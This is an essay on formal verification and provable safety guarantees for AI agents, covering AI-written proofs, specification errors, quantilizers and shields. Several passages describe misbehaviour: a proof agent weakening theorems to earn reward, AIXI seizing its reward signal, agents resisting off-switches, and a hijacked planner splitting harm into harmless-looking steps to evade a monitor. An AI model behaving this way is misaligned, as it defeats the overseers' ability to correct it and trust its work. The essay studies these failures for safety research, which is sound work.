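In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers by generating random programs, compiling each with several compilers and looking for disagreements in the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers. They also found a few in CompCert, but only in its unverified parts. One arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After the CompCert team fixed these errors, the researchers spent six years of processor time on testing and found no further case of it producing wrong code, while every other compiler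 they tested had produced some.

In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves.

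These results suggest that proofs remove the errors they cover, and the remaining bugs are mostly at the edges of what the proofs cover. The results also come from a time when only a few programs had proofs, because proofs took so much work. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of C. For CompCert, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one.

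### 239 proofs in a few weeks

AI has made proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the Claude model proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers started with 239 fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned each test into a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

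Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. While writing them, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

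The guarantee is narrower than seL4's. It covers 239 entry points to the libraries, for programs with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. It also rules out only crashes and similar failures. The faulty eight-bit ledger would pass, because it exits normally on every request while it overspends. Such errors are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude did prove a stronger claim about one program, the Linux version of the compression method zlib, which is that it follows its published standard.

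One strength of the project is that its proofs are about compiled programs instead of source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This matters because compilers still have serious bugs. The programming language Rust is designed so that ordinary code can never read memory that the program has already freed. In December, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude had found an ordinary five-line program that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old.

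However, a proof about one compiled program does not carry over to another. Most laptops and servers do not use RISC-V processors, and the same source code compiles to different instructions for each type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for x86, a far more common design that is harder to model. The proof covers everything a program does as it runs under Linux, but so far it has been done for only one program.

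### Signal

In November, Google DeepMind used AI to prove something closer to a cryptographic guarantee. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. Co-author Jonathan Katz had previously defended cryptographers' proofs against the charge that they lack rigour.

Earlier proofs about messaging protocols mostly covered the design on paper, but software can differ from its design in ways that matter, as Bluetooth and TLS showed. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead proved properties of the unmodified code as it runs on an Arm processor. These properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the protocol can become secure again after such a theft).

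An AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs, using a formal model of the processor's instructions. Lean's checker accepted a proof only if it established the specification that people had approved. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which readers have to trust.

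The project took four weeks, according to a *WIRED* report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. It found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and the proofs failed. This is evidence that the specifications are not so weak that any program would satisfy them.

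Nobody has to read the six million lines that a reader of Schneier's blog asked about, because a computer has already checked them. People do need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code, and DeepMind says that human experts reviewed every specification.

The proofs cover a small test program for two-person conversations, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also depend on the usual hardness assumptions, which no checker can test.

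### Thirteen bugs in verified libraries

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries made by the company Cryspen, as a case study in misleading claims of verification. The paper describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had not caught.

Nine of the bugs were in code without proofs. One caused real decryption failures in the part of Signal that regularly replaces its post-quantum keys. Another was a missing mandatory check in a key exchange, much like the one that had broken Bluetooth pairing. In a third, a counter could overflow, as in the eight-bit ledger, which would make the software encrypt different messages with the same one-time value.

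The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. One specification contained a wrong constant, another left out a mathematical step, and a proof about converting data into bytes was false. The fourth concerned ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, where a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs that assumed how certain Intel instructions behave.

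A week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen published *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which does not name that paper. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, one of them Bhargavan's own, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Cryspen was also revising its documentation to state more exactly what it had proved. Bhargavan stressed that libcrux was a young library, still in pre-release and only partly verified. Cryspen also does not prove that the compiled program resists side channels.

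Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, supports the case for verification. HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources, plus 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect it to particular systems. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is only about 1% of the total. Fonseca and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2017.

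The statement does not address the four bugs in specifications and proofs, which seem to be the more serious finding. Kobeissi reported several of the thirteen bugs only in a major rewrite after the first version, so Bhargavan may not have known about them in February. A proof against a specification with a wrong constant gives no reason to think the running program is right, though the program is not necessarily wrong. Users also have little reason to test a part they believe somebody has already proved correct.

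Kobeissi goes further in a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), which examines hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the language Cryspen uses for its proofs. The paper shows that insecure code can pass its tests and go through the translation without a warning. In some cases the translated version behaves differently from the original, so the proof is about a different program. In others, the user can declare a fact without proving it.

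Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that the two projects handled them very differently, for example in how clearly they documented what the proofs cover. Keles would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof relies on. This would help, because someone who read that libcrux had proofs for particular modules against particular specifications would know to test the rest.

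### Who writes the specification?

When proofs are easy to produce, most of the work shifts to the specification and the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that these are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but several benchmarks support their claim.

In one case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database whose servers use the Raft protocol to stay in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the software.

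Errors in specifications can be just as easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool made x a whole number, perhaps only by default. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim was true only because its condition never holds, and a checker would accept a proof of it. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

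This becomes more worrying when the AI system that writes the proof can also change the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so the easiest remaining way to earn the reward may be a valid proof of a useless theorem. DeepMind has people approve the specification before the agents start on the proof, which prevents this particular failure as long as the reviewers notice when a specification is too weak.

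A model of a machine or an existing program is easier to test than a specification, because the model can be compared with the real thing. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, function by function. They compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed a further review by a second agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports about Python itself.

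Such comparisons still show only that tests were passed. But many proofs can share one model of a processor, so each test the model passes supports all of them, as with a shared hardness assumption. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which proves theorems about limits on AI agents, uses Lean to check the reasoning and separately states the assumptions needed to apply the theorems to a deployed system.

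A specification can be checked only against people's intentions, and how hard it is to write depends on what they want. "The program does not crash" was easy to specify because the fuzz tests already checked for it. For Signal, DeepMind could draw on definitions of secrecy that cryptographers had argued over and corrected for four decades. Specifying that an agent never costs its owner more than 100 units would require a formal definition of cost that includes debts, contracts and second accounts, none of which appear in any model of a processor.

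## What would such a theorem about an AI agent have to state?

A theorem about what an agent can cost its owner has to define cost formally. It also has to describe the system and how the agent can act on it, and state the strategies it covers, its assumptions, and the highest probability of a violation it allows. For the spending cap, all of this fits in a few lines. For general-purpose AI systems, a group of researchers has published definitions in the style of cryptography, but they only cover attacks on the system by outsiders, so they don't address harm the system does to its owner.

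### The spending cap in full

The **system** is a ledger on an eight-bit processor that keeps a total T, starting at 0. The agent can send it a whole number a from 0 to 255. If a ≤ 100 − T, the ledger pays a and adds it to T. Otherwise it refuses. It reports the outcome before it reads the next request. A **strategy** is any rule, random or not, that chooses each request from the earlier replies and anything else the agent knows, including the ledger's code, with no limit on computing time. A **violation** occurs if the true sum P of all payments ever exceeds 100. The **assumptions** are that the processor behaves as its model describes, memory keeps what the ledger stores, and money leaves the account only through the ledger. The **bound** on the probability of a violation is 0 for every strategy.

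The proof for the eight-bit ledger is an induction. It can cover every strategy because the ledger accepts only a single number, and its programmer can work out what every possible input does. But an agent with a web browser can act on every site it reaches, and nobody can write down what all those actions would lead to.

The assumption that money leaves only through the ledger is the weakest part, but cryptography can replace it. Suppose the agent can also send orders directly to the bank. The bank pays only if an order carries a valid 64-bit authentication tag, which the ledger computes with a secret key, and it ignores any order number it has already processed. If the tags were truly random, a guess would be valid with probability 1/2⁶⁴, and a million guesses would succeed with a probability of at most one in 18 trillion. Real tags only look random, so the theorem has to allow for that:

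> For every strategy that runs for at most t steps and sends the bank at most a million orders, the probability that P ever exceeds 100 is at most 1 in 18 trillion, plus ε.

Here ε is the best advantage that any test with about the same running time has in telling the tags from random ones. If an agent could do better, the agent, ledger and bank together would make a better test. This is the same reduction as for the stream cipher. The owner no longer has to assume that the agent can't reach the bank, but the guarantee covers only agents with limited computing power, and it fails if the agent gets the key.

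### A ledger that never pays

A ledger that refuses every request also satisfies the bound, as does one that is switched off. The owner therefore also needs a theorem that the ledger pays whenever a ≤ 100 − T, which is easy to prove here. Cryptographers state a similar requirement for every cipher, usually called correctness, that the intended receiver must be able to recover the message. Without it, a scheme that replaced every message with a blank page would qualify as a cipher with perfect secrecy.

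*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defined both kinds of requirement for AI systems in general. Several groups had proposed ways to limit what AI agents may do, but the proposals were hard to compare without shared definitions.

Villa and colleagues describe all these systems, from simple classifiers to agents, as an "AIOracle" with two phases. In the LEARN phase, the system builds a model from data, in one or more rounds. In the INFER phase, it takes the model, a prompt from the user and context (such as the developer's instructions or the output of another program), and returns a result. For an agent, the result is code that another program runs. If a user asks for a summary of their unread emails, the result might be a short program that fetches the emails, calls INFER again to summarize them, and sends the user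 the summary.

The function φ(prompt, context, result) is 1 if the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the system answers that it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless, so φ is 0. Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it. Users, developers and regulators may also disagree about which results should count as acceptable.

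The completeness game tests whether the system works when nobody attacks it:

1. The challenger trains the model.
2. A procedure that has not seen the model chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The system returns a result, and the game ends with the value of φ.

The system is p-complete if the result is acceptable with probability at least p, whatever efficient procedure chooses the prompt.

In the security game, an adversary chooses the prompt and wins if the result is unacceptable. It may also be able to do up to four other things: see the model, tamper with the training data, choose the context, and try out the system before making its choice. A separate rule excludes trivial wins. For example, if an adversary trained the model in every round to answer that elephants can fly, it would not win by then asking whether they can.

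A p-complete system may fail with probability 1 − p even without an attack, so Villa and colleagues define the adversary's advantage as its chance of winning minus (1 − p). If p is 0.95 and an adversary gets an unacceptable result in 25% of games, its advantage is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. A small advantage does not make a system safe, because a system that fails half the time, attacked or not, gives every adversary an advantage of at most 0. One has to add 1 − p back to the advantage to find how often the constraint may fail.

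### When secrecy makes a classifier useless

Security and completeness can conflict. One standard definition of privacy for training data requires that an adversary who sees the model cannot tell which of two examples it was trained on. Villa and colleagues apply this definition to a classifier trained on n labelled pictures to distinguish cats from dogs.

If someone swaps the label on one picture, the definition guarantees that the trained classifier hardly changes. Now suppose they go on swapping labels, one picture at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". A good classifier trained on these pictures should give the opposite answers, but n tiny changes may not be enough to get it there. If the best adversary guesses right with probability 1/2 + ε, and the learning method treats the two labels alike, the classifier is right with a probability of at most

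1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 50.1%, barely better than chance. With an ε of one in a thousand, it is 150%, which rules out nothing. The conflict is therefore severe for the tiny advantages that cryptographers normally require, but a developer who accepts weaker privacy may still get a useful classifier.

### Combining a creative module with a boring one

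Villa and colleagues also want to prove properties of a large system from proofs about its parts. They split φ into two conditions, for example that a result is helpful and that it is harmless. A "creative" module proposes a result that should meet one condition, and a "boring" module checks whether it meets the other. If the boring module rejects the proposal, the user gets an empty result.

Suppose the modules do their own tasks correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The researchers argue that the combination can fail only if at least one module fails, so it succeeds with a probability p of at least

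p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If two modules succeed 99% and 98% of the time, their combination succeeds at least 97% of the time, but if each succeeds only half the time, the formula guarantees nothing. For security, a reduction turns an adversary against the combination into an adversary against either module by simulating the other one. The failure rates again add up. If attackers can make one module fail in at most 2% of games and the other in at most 3%, they can make the combination fail in at most 5%.

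The published proof is a sketch, and it seems to miss a case. Suppose the creative module always proposes something helpful but harmful, and the boring module correctly rejects it. Both modules do their tasks perfectly, so the formula gives a success rate of 100%, but the user only gets empty results. The theorem appears to need a further condition. It could count an empty result as acceptable, but then a system that always refuses would be complete. It could instead require that the creative module's proposals are usually both helpful and harmless.

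The argument for harmlessness alone is simpler and does not have this problem. As long as an empty result is harmless, a harmful result can reach the user only if the boring module wrongly accepts it.

### Putting the agent in the adversary's place

Villa and colleagues define security as stopping malicious actors "other than the model itself", and they classify harm from the model's own shortcomings as a safety issue. In their game, an outsider attacks the model by choosing its inputs. To guarantee that an optimizer cannot get around a constraint, the adversary in the theorem would have to be the agent itself.

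Their paper comes close to this in its criticism of Conseca, a system that writes a policy for each task an agent receives and checks every action the agent proposes against that policy. Conseca treats the agent's planner as trusted, but Villa and colleagues point out that an outsider might take over the planner with instructions hidden in an email or a web page. The planner could then predict the policy and propose actions that each look harmless but together do damage. Conseca could miss this because it checks actions one at a time.

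A ledger that only compared each payment with the cap would have the same weakness, since an agent could make four payments of 30 and spend 120. A theorem about an agent therefore has to define a violation as a condition on everything the agent has done, such as "P exceeds 100". φ applies to one result at a time, so it would detect such a series only if the context included all the earlier actions.

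The formalism could be adapted to a hostile agent. In the security game for the boring module, the adversary chooses both the prompt and the proposed result. A module that is secure in this game will almost always reject harmful proposals, even from a creative module that is deliberately trying to get them accepted, as long as the creative module stays within the limits the game sets for the adversary. The guarantee then depends entirely on the boring module, which Villa and colleagues expect to be about as complex as the module it checks. They do not construct one that is provably secure.

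### Advantages that cryptographers have

A cipher's users and its attackers are different people, so a receiver can discard a ciphertext that looks altered and lose nothing of value. An AI agent is both the source of the useful work and the suspected attacker. Rejecting everything it proposes would make it useless, so a constraint has to let some of its work through, and any of that work might do harm.

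The users of a cipher also have a secret key that the attacker lacks. Most safety constraints have nothing comparable. Whether a chemical is poisonous is a fact about the world, and a capable agent may know it better than its owner does. The bank's authentication tags rely on a key, but the key shows only that an order came from the ledger, not whether the order is harmful.

Harm has no agreed formal definition either, so the usual kind of reduction is hard to apply to an agent. The test built from an adversary against the stream cipher ends by checking whether the adversary guessed correctly. If winning means making φ equal 0 and no program can compute φ, a similar test can't check whether the adversary has won. Villa and colleagues could still prove their result about modules because the proof only adds up probabilities of failure and doesn't require detecting a failure. Tying an agent's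 good behaviour to a hard mathematical problem would probably require a violation that a computer can detect, such as a payment above the cap.

A cryptographer also has to decide how powerful an adversary to allow for. Key lengths usually leave a huge margin, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. In the December essay, Goldwasser advises designers to choose parameter sizes that will withstand the improvements AI brings to codebreaking. Nobody knows how to build a filter against harmful plans so that each small increase in its size doubles the effort an agent needs to get past it. There is also no known ceiling on how capable future agents could be, so any limit t in a theorem may turn out too low. The basic ledger needs no such limit, which is a good reason to prefer unconditional guarantees wherever the interface is simple enough to allow them.

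### The case for starting with definitions

Goldwasser thinks these difficulties are worth taking on. She has founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) The institute seeks precise definitions of safety, and mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before they deploy a system. It also plans to study whether such guarantees survive when systems are combined with tools, people and institutions, and to prove which goals are impossible.

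RESI takes modern cryptography as its model and does not assume that researchers will settle the definitions before they invent anything. They may find the right concept through a new protocol, or learn from an impossibility proof that they need to restate the problem.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody can define harm. Cryptographers also needed decades to get their definitions of secrecy right. But secrecy is a much narrower idea than harm, and the people who wanted it mostly agreed on what it was. Definitions of particular harms, such as leaking a password or spending too much, seem more likely to succeed than a definition of φ as a whole. The institute's founders also acknowledge that time is short. They say their approach "has to be" fast enough, and they hope to speed it up with AI tools for writing and checking proofs.

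Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that formal definitions also make mistakes easier to agree on. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximizes its reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. Because the design was fully formal, everyone could see that this followed from it. The inventor of a vaguer design could have replied that they hadn't meant that.

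The article also warns against adding complexity to make a system safe. The Enigma, Germany's cipher machine in the Second World War, had an extra part called a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels, scrambling it further. But the reflector also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

### Should a design have to outwit its own agent?

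Yudkowsky has long argued that people who work on AI safety need a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail instead of how it might work. The term comes from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the idea as a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist who doubts that "secure" software needs to be a separate subject. Arbital distinguishes security from other engineering by its "for every" claims. A bridge builder has to find one design that stays up, but the designer of a secure system has to find one that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach.

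Yudkowsky argues against building a hostile agent and then trying to contain it. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, if a program starts looking for ways to outwit its makers, "the design and methodology has already failed". If the AI is searching for a way onto the internet, containing it depends on its designers having thought of every way out, including ones that only a much more capable system would think of. The article still recommends keeping an AI under development disconnected from the internet, but only as a fallback, like the concrete shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor even though they do not plan for the core to melt. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's approach in which building powerful adversarial optimizers is "a silly idea" in any context.

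In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky says developers should ask how to keep each safety measure from setting the agent against them. This is hard to do for an off-switch, and Arbital describes how programmers' attempts to make an agent accept one may fail. If they reward the agent for having an off-switch, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want. If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build another agent to finish its task. The article calls the general problem of avoiding such conflicts a major open problem.

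A proof addresses part of Yudkowsky's worry, because the ledger's designer doesn't have to think of every way to overspend through the ledger. But the theorem covers only what passes through the ledger's interface, and the supplier's contract doesn't. An agent with no wish to overspend would be less likely to sign that contract. An owner would therefore want both the proof and an agent like this, because they protect against different failures.

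### Is a trained model an attacker?

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argues that the comparison with computer security is misleading because machine learning, like most fields, is unlike security. Pope thinks training a model is most like raising a child, which nobody does with a security mindset. Hostile users may try to trick a deployed model into ignoring its restrictions, but the model itself does not want them to succeed. Pope also notes that people can prove their expertise in computer security by breaking systems, because there are clear signs when a system is broken, and that alignment mostly lacks such signs.

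Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, so the disagreement is about the training that comes before. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that if an assumption developers rely on about the training process or the data is false, a system that learns better than people can discover this, or discover facts that follow from it. The developers want the system to act as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it to act on what is true. This conflict arises even though nobody intended it and the training process has no aims of its own.

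This argument shows what could happen if an assumption is false, but not how likely the assumption is to be false, and Pope could reply that most of the relevant assumptions are sound. The dispute matters for deciding how much effort to put into guarantees, but much less for what a guarantee has to state, because a theorem about every strategy covers friendly, confused and hostile agents. The adversary in a proof is only the worst case, and the agent that signs the supplier's contract may have no hostile intentions.

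Other sceptics accept that theory has served cryptography well but doubt it can do as much for deep learning, the method behind today's large models. They point out that people who secure real systems improve them step by step rather than seek airtight guarantees. Even RSA rests on a hardness assumption, and proofs about encryption do not cover how a company keeps its keys private. Neural networks are also much harder to describe mathematically than ciphers.

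The force of this objection depends on which component the proof has to cover. The ledger's theorem needs no theory of deep learning, because it covers only a few lines of code and holds whatever requests the agent sends. Randomized smoothing likewise treats the classifier inside it as a black box. But a module that judges whether an agent's plans are harmful would probably have to be a large neural network, so the proof would have to be about that network.

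## What has been proved about agents that optimize?

Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee about optimizing agents, and neither requires explaining how the agent thinks. One kind restricts how the agent picks among its options, and the other covers a simpler component that the agent's actions must pass through. Each guarantee depends on something its proof does not supply, such as a trusted record of human behaviour or an accurate model of the environment.

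### Choosing at random from the best one percent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a more cautious alternative to an ordinary optimizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a competent person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

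Suppose a purchasing manager has 1,000 ways to obtain supplies and is equally likely to use any of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of the ten that score best, each with probability 1/10. If the highest-scoring way is disastrous, the manager would choose it once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer once in ten, and an optimizer every time.

The general bound takes two lines. Let D(a) be the probability of the action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for every action

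Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of the action a, where c can be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. The bound holds for every non-negative cost at once, including harms that nobody has thought of.

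To bound the chance of a disaster, let the cost be 1 if a disaster happens and 0 otherwise. If the trusted person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, per action. Over 100 actions, these probabilities add up to at most 1%.

The argument resembles a reduction in cryptography. An action drawn from the base distribution falls in the top fraction with probability q, and in that case it has the same distribution as the quantilizer's choice. So if the quantilizer causes a disaster with probability p, the base distribution causes one with probability at least q·p. A dangerous quantilizer would therefore imply a dangerous base distribution, just as a successful attack on the stream cipher would imply a weak generator. The reduction loses a factor of 1/q, and the belief that the base distribution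 is safe replaces the hardness assumption.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this limit on cost. If a strategy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a cost that falls only on that action will break the bound. The best strategy within the bound therefore picks the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as often as the base distribution does and drops the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

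A more obvious design maximizes the score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such an agent's losses can be arbitrarily large. The agent tends to settle on a single action, and if the base distribution almost never includes that action, the ratio of the agent's probability of taking it to the base distribution's has no useful upper limit.

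Developers face a related problem when they train a language model to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. They often keep the language model close to an earlier reference model, and the reward model may be accurate only on the kind of answers the reference model gives. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that the χ²-divergence, a measure of distance between the trained model and the reference model, limits how far that accuracy carries over. The χ²-divergence is calculated from the squares of the same ratios that a quantilizer caps.

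### Where would the trusted distribution come from?

Taylor's theorem does not show that the base distribution is safe. If the trusted person causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions instead of once in a million, the same quantilizer may cause one in 10 actions. Random sampling can check the base distribution, and the result is useful because a quantilizer makes a rare action at most 1/q times as likely. But ruling out a risk above one in a million takes about three million samples without a disaster. In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people, so the bound would multiply the model's risk instead of the people's.

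The figure of 1% for 100 actions also requires that each action carry a risk of at most one in a million on its own, whatever the agent did before. This condition doesn't cover harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as the four payments of 30 that together exceed a cap of 100. If the agent quantilizes each action separately, it can make a particular sequence of n actions (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q = 1/8, that is a factor of 64 for two actions. With q = 0.01 and 100 actions, it is 10²⁰⁰, and the bound is worthless. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such repeated games. The agent could instead rank complete plans of 100 actions and pick from the top 1%, which keeps the factor at 100. But then it can be no more selective about the whole plan than it was about each action.

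The guarantee is also weak if ordinary actions often have large hidden effects. Suppose half of them gain a million dollars and the other half lose a million. A person who acts normally breaks even on average, but the top 1% by visible score might consist entirely of losing actions. The theorem still holds, but the expected loss under the base distribution, ignoring the gains, is $500,000, so it only limits the quantilizer's expected loss to $50 million, when no action can lose more than $1 million. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* considers such unbounded effects the right assumption for a fully autonomous agent, since its actions may have complicated effects long afterwards.

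Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, while the real aim was to reach the finish line. Ordinary optimizers scored high on all three tasks but did badly at what the designer wanted. The quantilizers always did better than the optimizers, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at making a simulated robot hop forward. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theorem's conditions held. Even there, the guarantee did not strictly apply, because the trained networks only approximated quantilizers. The experiments are small, but they suggest that approximation errors can matter as much as the bound.

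An old worry about agents that are content with a good enough result is that they might build an ordinary optimizer, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer addresses this worry because it will build one at most 1/q times as often as the trusted source would.

### Shields that plan ahead

A designer who has no trusted distribution may still have a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used such models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to protect agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such learning has no safety guarantee, either during training or in use. A shield is a monitor that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

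The ledger with the spending cap is a very simple shield. It only has to check the next payment, because the owner's money is safe until that payment goes through. Other violations become unavoidable well before they happen. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A shield against such violations must block any action that might make one unavoidable.

To find these actions, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the situation as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model. The standard way to solve such a game is as follows:

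1. Mark every state that violates the constraint as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action available there could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The states that remain form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in that region.

The proof is an induction like the one for the ledger. The agent starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one action that keeps the agent inside the region, whatever the environment does, since otherwise step 2 would have marked that state. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent never leaves the region or reaches a violation. The proof holds for any agent, even one that is trying to force a violation.

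One of the paper's examples is a tank that holds 100 liters of hot water. Water flows out at up to 1 liter per second and, when a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 liters, 6 liters could flow in before it can close the valve, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. The game has 602 states, few enough for a computer to check them all.

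Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if the action would be risky in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. A forbidden action may still be safe in reality. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 10 liters per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 69 liters. A more precise model would let the shield allow more safe actions, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

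The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If a faulty pump delivers 3 liters per second, a valve opened at 93 liters can bring the total to 102 and overflow the tank. The theorem would still be true, because a controller has to work only in environments that fit the model, and the construction therefore counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield.

Shielding can also leave the agent itself unsafe. If the shield replaces bad choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, in which case its owner cannot safely remove the shield after training.

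*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically writes the model for small simulated worlds, such as one with slippery ground near lava and another with an opponent that tries to catch the agent. Users do not have to write or look at the model. This works because a simulation is a program with known rules. No such program exists for a real water tank or the internet.

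### When nobody knows the right model

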